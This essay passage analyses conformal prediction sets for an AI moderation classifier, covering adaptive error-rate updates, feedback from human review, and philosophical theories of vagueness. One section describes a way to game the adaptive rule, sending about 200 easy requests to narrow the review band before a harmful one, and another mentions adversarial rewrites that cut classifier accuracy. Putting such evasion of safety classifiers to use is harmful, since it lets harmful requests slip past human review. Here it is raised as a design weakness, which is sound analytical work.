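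The proof takes a few lines. If αₜ drops below 0, the next set includes every label, so it can't miss and αₜ goes up again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the next set is empty, so it misses and αₜ goes down. The value therefore never strays more than γ outside the range from 0 to 1. After T items, it has moved by γ times the sum of all the differences α − errₜ. Because the total movement is limited, the average difference must shrink as T grows:

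|average error rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1−α₁) + γ) / (γT).

With α₁ = α = 10%, the average error rate over T items is guaranteed to be within 181/T of the target, so it takes 18,100 items to guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point. This holds for any sequence of items, even if the policy changes partway through, provided that the labels follow the new policy after the change.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on stock-market volatility. For Fannie Mae's shares during the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed α gave coverage well below 90%, while the adaptive rule stayed within random variation of the 90% target. They show results for four of the 12 stocks, chosen because the fixed α clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive rule did well on all 12.

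*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that the guarantee is weaker than the ordinary one because it covers only the average over the stream. Controlling missed harmful requests also requires a separate αₜ for each class. With a 5% target and harmful requests at 2% of traffic, the bound guarantees an average error rate within five percentage points of the target only after 3,820 harmful requests, or about 191,000 requests in all.

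Under this update rule, whether a request counts as "borderline" can depend on whether the sets for earlier, unrelated requests were correct, a consequence Gibbs and Candès don't discuss. In the 19-item example, the bike-lock request has a p-value of 25% for "safe" and 20% for "harmful", so it gets both labels only while αₜ is below 20%. Suppose αₜ has risen to 19.95% after a long run of correct sets. The bike-lock request would go to a reviewer. If the set for one more unrelated request is correct, αₜ rises to 20%, and the same bike-lock request gets only the label "safe" and an automatic answer. If the next set misses, αₜ falls to 19.55% and the bike-lock request would get both labels again.

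The adaptive rule therefore loses the consistency that made two-label sets defensible as an administrative category. Someone could also exploit the rule by sending easy requests, such as soup recipes, to narrow the band before sending a harmful one. By the same arithmetic, 200 easy requests in a row raise αₜ from 10% to 20%. With a smaller γ, this would require more requests, but the rule would also respond more slowly to real changes.

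### Learning only from reviewed requests

The adaptive rule needs the correct label after every prediction. A moderation team normally gets labels only for the requests it sends to reviewers, which breaks the rule in a way that is easy to miss. The following argument is derived from the update, not from a published experiment.

If reviewers label only two-label requests, errₜ is 0 for every request they see, because a two-label set always contains the correct label. Each review then raises αₜ by 0.0005, and nothing lowers it. In the 19-item example, αₜ goes from 10% to 20% after 200 reviews, q falls from 0.65 to 0.50, and the band from 0.35 to 0.65 shrinks to requests scoring exactly 0.50. The queue is then practically empty, so no more labels arrive and αₜ stops changing. The team has recorded no errors in 200 reviews, but the error rate on automatic decisions has risen to about 20%.

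Escalating empty sets as well doesn't solve the problem. An empty set always misses, so each one lowers αₜ by 0.0045. Two-label sets appear when αₜ is below the classifier's error rate and empty sets appear when it is above, so the updates move αₜ towards that error rate, whatever the target. If the classifier is wrong about 20% of requests, αₜ settles near 20%. Among the reviewed requests, 10% of sets will have missed, matching the target, but the miss rate across all traffic will be about 20%.

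Researchers have studied several kinds of partial feedback, but most provide more information than this. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) assumes that the system sees the correct label only when the prediction set contains it. In the paper's example, users of a search tool can point out the right document if it is among the results. If nobody can, that shows the set missed it. A moderation system gets no feedback when it wrongly gives a request the single label "safe". The paper also assumes that the data come from an unchanging source, which *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) does not.

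The method of Skalse and colleagues, whose tests on harmful prompts the previous section described, is the closest match to moderation. For each request, their system either outputs a prediction set or obtains the correct label, so it gets no feedback on whether the sets it outputs are right. It chooses which requests to get labels for at random, regardless of what their prediction sets would have been.

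From one label, the system can work out how every candidate threshold would have done on that request. It keeps a running total for each threshold, rewarding those that would have covered the label and giving tighter ones a larger reward. It divides the losses by the probability of asking for a label, so that the few labelled requests represent the rest. It then chooses thresholds at random, strongly favouring those with the highest totals.

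For T requests, the system asks about a share T^(−1/3) of them. Its expected coverage is at least β − (2√(ln m) + 1)/T^(1/3), where β is a level the team chooses and m is the number of candidate thresholds. With 32 thresholds and a million requests, the system asks about 1% of them, and its guaranteed expected coverage is 4.7 points below β. With 10,000 requests, it asks about 4.6%, and expected coverage could be as much as 22 points below β, which is too large a gap to be reassuring.

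Results on the harmful prompts were better than the guarantee. The adversarial rewrites reduced the classifier's accuracy from 78.5% to 59.1%, so the shift was substantial. Skalse and colleagues compared their method, which used about 5% of the labels, with the adaptive rule of Gibbs and Candès, which used all of them. The adaptive rule produced modestly smaller sets for the same coverage. Skalse and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, choosing which requests to label based on the requests themselves does no better than choosing them at random at a fixed rate. The proofs require that the sequence of requests doesn't depend on the system's decisions. This condition is hard to meet in moderation because people who rewrite a request after each refusal violate it.

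A team can have reviewers label a random sample of the single-label decisions as well as the two-label queue. When it estimates error rates or updates αₜ, it should weight each reviewed decision by the inverse of its chance of selection. If reviewers label 2% of the single-label decisions, each miss they find represents about 50 misses.

The audit has to be large because harmful requests are rare among the automatic answers. In the worked example, 10 of 8,714 automatic answers (0.11%) go to harmful requests before the new kind of attack appears, and 25 of 8,729 (0.29%) do afterward. An audit of 500 answers would find about 0.6 harmful ones on average before the change and 1.4 after it, a difference too small to justify an alarm. An audit of 10,000 would find about 11 before and 29 after, which is a clear difference. But a team that audits 500 answers a week would need 20 weeks to reach 10,000,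 and the attackers may well have stopped using that attack by then.

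## Whether a two-label set matches a philosophical account of vagueness

Philosophers disagree about what makes a case borderline, so a two-label set might fit one theory of vagueness and not another. In particular, they disagree about whether a borderline request has a correct label, while the coverage guarantee assumes that every request has one. A series of nearly identical requests shows how the theories differ.

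### A series with no obvious place to stop

Imagine 101 requests about bicycle locks, numbered 0 to 100. Request 0 asks how a lock works, and request 100 asks for a plan to steal a neighbour's bicycle tonight. Each request goes further than the one before by a detail too small for any reviewer to treat as decisive. This sets up the sorites paradox, which takes its name from the Greek word for "heap":

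1. Request 0 is safe.
2. If any request in the series is safe, the next one is safe too.
3. Therefore request 100 is safe.

The reasoning is valid, and the conclusion is false. But rejecting step 2 seems to imply that the series contains a last safe request, immediately followed by a harmful one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* entry, competent users of a word like "bald" apparently "both must, and must not, draw a line" in such a series.

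A conformal system sets exact cutoffs. Suppose the harm score rises by 0.01 with each request, so that request 30 scores 0.30. The table applies some of the thresholds from earlier examples to these scores.

| Thresholds | Only "safe" | Both labels | Neither label | Only "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-conditional, cut-offs 0.3 and 0.6 | 0–29 | 30–60 | None | 61–100 |
| Shared, q = 0.65 | 0–34 | 35–65 | None | 66–100 |
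| Shared, q = 0.44 | 0–44 | None | 45–55 | 56–100 |

In the first row, request 29 gets an automatic answer and request 30 goes to a reviewer, though nobody could give the two users a reason for treating their requests differently. The counterpart of step 2 of the paradox is "if any request gets only 'safe', so does the next one". This is false, and anyone with the calibration file can look up where it fails.

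Real scores would not rise so steadily. If requests 40, 41 and 42 scored 0.28, 0.33 and 0.29, the set would change from {safe} to {safe, harmful} and back again. If the scores jumped from 0.3 to 0.7, as Claude's did on the emails, no request in the series would get both labels at q = 0.65.

### A sharp boundary that nobody can know

Epistemicism is the view that vague words have sharp boundaries and that vagueness is our ignorance of where they lie. In *Vagueness* (1994), Williamson argues that if someone takes a heap apart grain by grain, the loss of one particular grain stops it being a heap, although nobody can find out which grain. On this view the lock series has a last safe request, perhaps number 50, and step 2 of the paradox is false there. In *Précis of "Vagueness"* (1997), Williamson counts it as a large advantage of the view that every statement is still true or false and ordinary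 logic does not have to change.

The theory has to explain why nobody could find the boundary. Williamson, in *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, calls borderline cases "unavoidable ignorance for a special sort of reason". The meaning of a word depends on how people use it, and a change in use too slight for speakers to notice would move the boundary a little. Suppose the last safe request in a series is number 50 but could easily have been any from 45 to 55. Someone who calls request 48 safe is right. But if people had used the word "safe" slightly more strictly, the speaker would have said the same thing and been wrong, so being right is too much a matter of luck to count as knowledge. *Can Vagueness Cut Out at Any Order* states the general requirement that a sentence is knowable only if it is true under every interpretation that could easily have been the correct one. By this requirement, requests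 46 to 55 are borderline.

Williamson's epistemicism fits conformal prediction better than the other theories do, because both assume that every request has one correct label. The coverage guarantee then has a clear meaning even for a borderline case like request 50. But the guarantee concerns the labels in the calibration set, and annotators can't know the correct label of a borderline request any more than anyone else can. Suppose 10% of requests are borderline and annotators mislabel half of them but no others. Then 5% of all labels are wrong, and 90% coverage of the annotators' labels guarantees only 85% coverage of the correct ones, a shortfall that no audit could measure if Williamson is right.

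A two-label set doesn't match Williamson's account because it reflects a different kind of ignorance. Vecsey (2012), in *On the Epistemic Status of Borderline Cases*, stresses that Williamson means more than a lack of information: nobody could know the answer even in principle. A classifier's ignorance is often easy to fix. For example, more Welsh training data would probably lead it to give the Welsh soup recipe a single label. Requests that get both labels can also fall anywhere in a series. With cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.6, the two-label band in the lock series covers all ten borderline requests and 21 clear ones, and a worse classifier could easily put its band somewhere else.

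Williamson distinguishes two reasons a judge may go wrong about whether Jack is bald. Jack could have had more hair, which Williamson calls a worldly difference, or "bald" could have had a slightly stricter meaning, which he calls a semantic difference. He holds that only the semantic kind produces borderline cases. Calibration measures something closer to the worldly kind. It counts how often the classifier misjudges requests while the meaning of "harmful" stays fixed, so it gives no information about what would happen if that meaning changed.

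Many philosophers reject epistemicism because they can't believe that our loose use of a word fixes an exact boundary. Wright (1994), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, describes the more usual picture, in which a vague concept picks out its cases the way a blurred shadow picks out part of a background. On this picture the boundary itself is blurred, and more knowledge wouldn't sharpen it. Wright warns that the picture soon becomes unstable, and the remaining theories try in different ways to make it precise.

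### True however the word is made precise

*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. People could make "harmful" precise in many ways without changing how the word applies to clear cases. On this theory, called supervaluationism, a sentence is true if it is true on all of these admissible readings, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Fine calls truth on every reading "super-truth" and explains informally that "truth is secured if it does not turn upon what one means".

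Suppose the admissible readings of a theft policy put the last safe request anywhere from number 45 to number 55. Request 30 is safe on all of them, so "request 30 is safe" is true. "Request 50 is safe" is true on some readings and false on others, so it is neither true nor false. But "request 50 is safe or harmful" is true, because on each reading it is one or the other. Step 2 of the paradox is false because every reading has a last safe request, although no single request is last on all readings.

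Fine's main argument for supervaluationism is based on logical links between borderline statements, which he calls penumbral connections. Suppose a blob is on the border between pink and red and is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and small" is indefinite, but "The blob is pink and red" is false, because no reading makes a thing both pink and red. Both sentences have indefinite parts, so a theory that determines the status of an "and" sentence from the status of its parts would give them the same status. Keefe (2000) also defends a form of supervaluationism, because it allows for the lack of sharp boundaries with almost no departure from standard logic.

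A two-label set looks much like Fine's account of request 50, but the resemblance is limited. In both, the correct label is certain to be in {safe, harmful}, but neither label is certain on its own. However, prediction sets depend on α, and the bike-lock request got only "safe" at α = 20%, whereas super-truth has no error rate to adjust. The empty set also has no counterpart in Fine's account, since every reading makes a request either safe or harmful.

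Prediction sets can also violate penumbral connections. In Fine's example, if Herbert counts as bald, so does a man with fewer hairs. Likewise, if it is harmful to explain how to open a stranger's bicycle lock, it is harmful to explain that and also how to sell the bicycle. A classifier might score the shorter request 0.62 for harm and the longer one 0.28, perhaps because the longer one is politely worded. The sets would then be {harmful} for the shorter request and {safe} for the longer one, which no reading of "harmful" allows. A team could collect pairs like this and count the violations without deciding which label either request deserves.

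The most important difference is the source of the doubt. On Fine's theory, a request is borderline because it is safe on some readings of the policy and harmful on others. Ordinary calibration uses one set of labels, which reflects either a single reading or an unrecorded mixture of the readings that different annotators had in mind.

### Calibrating under several readings

A closer match would build the readings into the calibration. The following construction is a proposal, not a published method.

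1. Write several precise readings of the policy. They must agree on the clear cases and may differ on the rest.
2. Label the calibration items separately under each reading.
3. Score every request under each reading. A guard model that takes the policy as part of its input could do this with a different policy text each time.
4. Calibrate each reading separately and build a prediction set for each.
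5. Take the union, which contains every label that appears in at least one of these sets.

Suppose a policy forbids "helping people to steal". On a narrow reading, a request is harmful only if the user says they intend to steal. On a middle reading, it is harmful if the answer would mostly help thieves, and on a broad reading, if the answer would noticeably help any thief. The results in the table are invented.

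| Request | Narrow | Middle | Broad | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan to steal a neighbour's bicycle | {harmful} | {harmful} | {harmful} | {harmful} |
| Opening a bike lock without the key | {safe} | {safe, harmful} | {harmful} | {safe, harmful} |
| Soup recipe in English | {safe} | {safe} | {safe} | {safe} |
| Soup recipe in Welsh | {safe, harmful} | {safe, harmful} | {safe, harmful} | {safe, harmful} |

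A single label in the union is a rough counterpart of super-truth, subject to the error rates. The separate sets are more useful because they distinguish two cases that an ordinary two-label set does not separate. The bike-lock request gets opposite verdicts on the narrow and broad readings, so the policy leaves it open and a person has to decide. The Welsh recipe gets both labels on every reading, so the uncertainty comes from the classifier, and a Welsh speaker could resolve it in seconds.

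For each reading, the union still contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α, because it includes that reading's whole set. Covering the labels of all the readings at once requires a stricter procedure. With three readings at α = 5%, the union could miss at least one reading's label up to 15% of the time. Running each reading at 5%/3 lowers this limit to 5% and requires at least 59 calibration items. Alternatively, the team can give each calibration item its worst nonconformity score over the three readings and compute a single threshold from those scores, which also gives the joint guarantee.

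An epistemicist could use the same construction. On Williamson's view, only one reading is correct, but speakers can't tell which, and they can know a verdict only if it also holds on all the close alternative readings. The same requests would therefore go to review under both theories, but the theories differ on whether each of these requests has a correct label that the reviewer could get wrong.

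The method's weak point is the choice of readings. Adding a reading never shrinks the union, so one eccentric reading, on which any mention of tools is harmful, could make half the traffic borderline. Fine's framework partly guards against this, because it requires that making a word more precise not overturn settled verdicts. If the old policy plainly allowed explanations of how to open a lock, a version that forbids them is a new policy, not a reading of the old one. The method also needs several times as much labelling, and it fails if the guard model gives the same scores whatever policy text it receives. It would identify the request for a manipulative letter to a former partner as borderline only if someone had written a reading that covers emotional pressure.

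### Neither label or both

Some theories treat a borderline sentence as neither true nor false (a truth-value gap), and others treat it as both (a glut). Supervaluationism is a gap theory. Its glut counterpart is subvaluationism, which Dominic Hyde proposed in his 1997 paper "From Heaps and Gaps to Heaps of Gluts". In subvaluationism, a sentence is true if at least one admissible reading makes it true. If request 50 is borderline, "request 50 is safe" and "request 50 is harmful" are both true, but "request 50 is safe and harmful" is not, because no single reading makes it true.

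The empty set cannot be treated as the gap in these theories, or the two-label set as the glut, because the same request can switch between the two kinds of set, as described earlier. Under that mapping, the bike-lock request would change from both safe and harmful to neither just because a manager tolerated more errors.

Two-label sets and empty sets can mark different requests as borderline, so the choice between them is more than a matter of words. In the lock series, the two-label band runs from request 35 to request 65 at q = 0.65, while the empty band runs from 45 to 55 at q = 0.44, so request 40 is only in the first. A defender could cite Fine's suggestion that the dispute between gaps and gluts may be "purely verbal". What a gap theorist calls "true", a glut theorist can call "true and not false", and every statement in one vocabulary has a translation in the other. But such a translation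 keeps the same borderline cases, and changing from two-label sets to empty sets does not.

Subvaluationism fits the union of readings, because the union contains each label that some reading supports. This fit is only a modest success, since critics find serious problems with the theory. Odrowąż-Sypniewska, in *Heaps and Gluts*, argues that it shares the main shortcomings of supervaluationism and that its solution to the sorites paradox is unsatisfactory. *The prospects of a paraconsistent response to vagueness* defends it against the charge that it is more radical than supervaluationism, but concludes that neither theory gives an adequate account of vagueness.

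"No verdict" may also be the wrong description of borderline cases. Fine illustrates vagueness with an invented word. A number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, and nothing settles the numbers in between. *Vagueness, Response Dependence and Rule Following* (2005), by Crispin Wright, objects to this account using another invented word. All dogs are "dommals", and only mammals are "dommals". Someone who has learned the word and is asked whether a cat is a dommal will answer that the definition gives them no authority to judge. By contrast, competent speakers do give verdicts on borderline cases of "bald", and those verdicts vary.

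This difference could help a moderation team. Suppose a policy lists some requests as always allowed and others as always forbidden, and doesn't cover the rest. This is a dommal-style gap, and the policy writers can close it by adding a sentence. When reviewers who know the whole policy keep giving different verdicts with some confidence, the policy's wording is vague, and another sentence may only move the vagueness elsewhere. A two-label set can occur in either situation, so someone has to look at how people respond to tell which one it is.

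### Degrees of truth and degrees of evidence

Degree theories replace true and false with a scale. "Request 50 is harmful" might be true to degree 0.5, and each step of the paradox is not quite fully true, so small losses add up over a hundred steps. The idea is attractive here because a conformal system already produces graded numbers. Égré traces a related idea to the mathematician Émile Borel, who argued in 1907 that questions about heaps are "badly put, if one requires a yes or no answer" and proposed smooth probability curves in place of a sharp cutoff.

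The bike-lock request's p-values, 25% for "safe" and 20% for "harmful", are not degrees of truth. A p-value compares an item with other items of the same label, so even a clear case can have a low one. Suppose every harmful request in the traffic is a clear case, and the team calibrates on harmful examples separately. If no scores tie, the p-values of new harmful requests for the label "harmful" spread evenly between 0 and 1, by the same counting argument that proves coverage. About a fifth of these plainly harmful requests then have p-values of 20% or less, no higher than the bike-lock request's, and would count as barely harmful if p-values were degrees of truth.

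*Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (Koning and van Meer, 2026) describes prediction sets that give each label a degree of exclusion between 0 and 1, whereas an ordinary set either includes or excludes each label. The correct label's degree of exclusion is guaranteed to be at most α on average. Dividing the degree by α gives an e-value, a measure of evidence against a label that averages at most 1 when the label is correct. At α = 5%, a degree of 0.5 becomes an e-value of 10, which Koning and van Meer interpret as excluding the label at an error level of 1/10, or 10%. Full exclusion gives an e-value of 20, which corresponds to the usual 5%.

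Fuzzy prediction sets would solve some practical problems. In the email experiment, random tie-breaking gave one email a 31% chance of being flagged. A fuzzy set could instead exclude "legitimate" to degree 0.31, and sending the email again would give the same result. Averaging the fuzzy sets from several classifiers would also make the result less sensitive to any one classifier, and the average is still a valid fuzzy set however closely the originals depend on each other. If three of four classifiers exclude "safe" at α = 5% and the fourth does not, the average degree is 0.75, which amounts to exclusion at about 6.7%.

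The degrees still measure evidence against a label, not how far the label applies. The guarantee assumes that one label is fully correct, which a degree theorist denies for borderline cases. The Welsh soup recipe might get a degree of exclusion near 0 for both labels. Reading these as degrees of truth would make the recipe almost completely safe and almost completely harmful, when they only show that the system has learned nothing about it. The email's 0.31 came from a tie between scores. Koning and van Meer trace fuzzy confidence sets to a 2005 proposal by Geyer and Meeden for small samples of discrete data, so the word "fuzzy" doesn't imply a connection with vague words.

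Fine's example of the pink and red blob counts against any degree theory that gives an "and" statement a middling value whenever both parts have one. He also objects to putting truth on a continuous scale from 0 to 1, as Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy logic does, because we could not then say that Herbert is a clear borderline case of a bald man. The share of people who would call a request harmful, which some methods in the third view estimate, is closer to Borel's idea than any p-value is. But a share of 50% describes how people answer, and concluding that the request is half harmful requires a further argument.

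### When either verdict is allowed

Another family of theories treats a borderline case as one where a competent speaker may apply the word or withhold it. Shapiro's *Vagueness in Context* (2006) holds that in some cases a speaker can go either way without violating the meaning of the word or the facts, and that what counts as "tall" can shift during a conversation. Diana Raffman's *Unruly Words* (2014) develops a similar idea, which she calls the multiple range theory. As a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews summarises it, words like "harmful" have several permissible ways of applying to a range of cases, even when the context is completely fixed. Sainsbury's *Vagueness and Semantic Methodology* (2015) lists among Raffman's salient claims that the difference between permissible and mandatory application marks vague words and is irrelevant to others.

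This gives the most natural interpretation of {safe, harmful}, as a list of the verdicts a reviewer may give. It would also explain why the request should go to a person, since neither automatic action would be required. But the system includes a label whenever it fails to exclude that label, which is a much weaker condition than a reviewer being permitted to give it. No reviewer would be permitted to call the Welsh soup recipe harmful, yet its prediction set contains both labels.

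If both verdicts on request 50 are permissible, the request has no single correct label for a set to contain. Permissive theories therefore fit well with the third view, under which calibration uses labels drawn from several annotators, provided that the annotators disagree because the meaning of "harmful" permits either verdict.

Annotation studies could test that condition by asking each person, after their verdict, whether someone who gave the opposite answer would be making a mistake. Counting votes isn't enough because, as the reclaimed slur example showed, half the annotators may think the other half are mistaken. If most say no, the request is a good candidate for a borderline case in Shapiro's sense. If most say yes, the annotators disagree about values, or each group thinks the other misunderstands the policy.

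The lock series allows another test. In the "forced march" version of the paradox, a judge goes through the series and has to give a verdict on every item. Raffman presents experimental evidence of hysteresis, meaning that the point at which people change their verdict depends on the verdicts they have just given. Suppose annotators going up the series switch from "safe" to "harmful" at request 56 on average, and the same people coming down switch back at request 47. They then give both verdicts on the requests in between, and the only difference is the order in which they read them.

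Such a result would also bear on a philosophical dispute. Shapiro's solution to the paradox requires shifts of context, and Sweeney objects that these have no motivation apart from solving it. Evidence that ordinary judges shift in this way would provide an independent motivation.

Prediction sets don't behave like these judges. With fixed thresholds, a request's set depends only on its score, so the order of requests has no effect. Order does matter with the adaptive rule of Gibbs and Candès, because a run of easy requests, such as soup recipes, can narrow the band of scores that get both labels. No human judge would change their mind about a request involving locks for that reason.

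### Borderline cases of "borderline"

A vague word has no sharp line between its clear cases and its clear non-cases, and it also seems to have none between its clear cases and its borderline ones. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, twilight is borderline between day and night, but we are just as uncertain about when twilight begins. Fine adds that if Herbert is a borderline case of baldness, a man with slightly fewer hairs may be a borderline case of a borderline case.

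Higher-order vagueness is a problem for any theory that divides requests into safe, harmful and borderline. If it is absurd that one small detail could turn a safe request into a harmful one, it is hardly less absurd that one small detail could turn a clear case into a borderline one. A conformal system draws such a line between requests 29 and 30. Adding a buffer zone of "possibly borderline" requests, say from 25 to 29, moves the line to between 24 and 25, and adding another buffer moves it again.

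Williamson's explanation of our ignorance predicts higher-order vagueness, and he counts this in its favour. In the lock series, speakers can know that a request is safe only if it is safe under every boundary that could easily have been the actual one, so they can know this only about requests up to 45. But the boundary could easily have been at 45 instead of 50, and then speakers could have known only about requests up to 40. Request 43 is therefore a clear case, but nobody can know that it is one. If the margin stays at five requests, each further level of knowing that you know removes five more, and at the tenth level only request 0 is left.

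The group of requests that get both labels has sharp boundaries. They are set by stored thresholds, so anyone can check which side a request falls on. A different calibration set would have put the boundaries elsewhere, and a team could show this by resampling its calibration items and reporting how often each request gets both labels. One request might get them in 55% of the resamples and another in nearly all. The boundaries would then look blurred, but this blur comes from the limited number of labelled examples. Collecting more would reduce it without making the word "borderline" any less vague.

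### Choosing the line

The mismatch over sharp edges need not worry a moderation team. Many rules draw an exact line through a vague region because someone has to apply them. A country may set the voting age at 18 although nobody believes that people mature overnight. Similarly, the team can set a rule that requests scoring from 0.3 to 0.6 go to a reviewer, while admitting that request 29 is no clearer than request 30.

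Legal philosophy offers some support. Silk asks whether theories of vagueness have any implications for legal theory, and recommends separating questions about what words mean from questions about how judges ought to interpret and decide. How a moderation team should route requests is a question of the second kind. The sorites paradox doesn't rule out an exact cutoff for sending requests to review, just as it doesn't rule out a fixed voting age.

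Reviewers also keep the discretion Hart describes when the two-label region has an exact edge. The thresholds determine only who looks at a request, and the reviewer still has to consider the policy's purposes and take responsibility for the verdict. Some legal theorists hold that vagueness can't be removed from law, while others argue that the law's further resources let judges decide every case consistently. If the first group is right, two careful reviewers may reach opposite verdicts on request 50 without either misapplying the policy. A team that wants equal treatment would then need a rule beyond the policy's wording, such as following earlier decisions on similar requests.

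A voting age of 18, however, is defensible because it falls among the ages at which maturity is open to reasonable dispute. A voting age of 4 would be just as exact and easy to apply, but the need to draw a line somewhere wouldn't justify it. The classifier and α decide where a two-label band falls, so it may not cover the disputed requests. It can include the Welsh soup recipe and leave out the manipulative letter, and then no reviewer gets to use discretion on the letter. The defence by stipulation therefore needs evidence that the band overlaps with the requests people find borderline, and on Civil Comments the correlation with disagreement was only 0.28.
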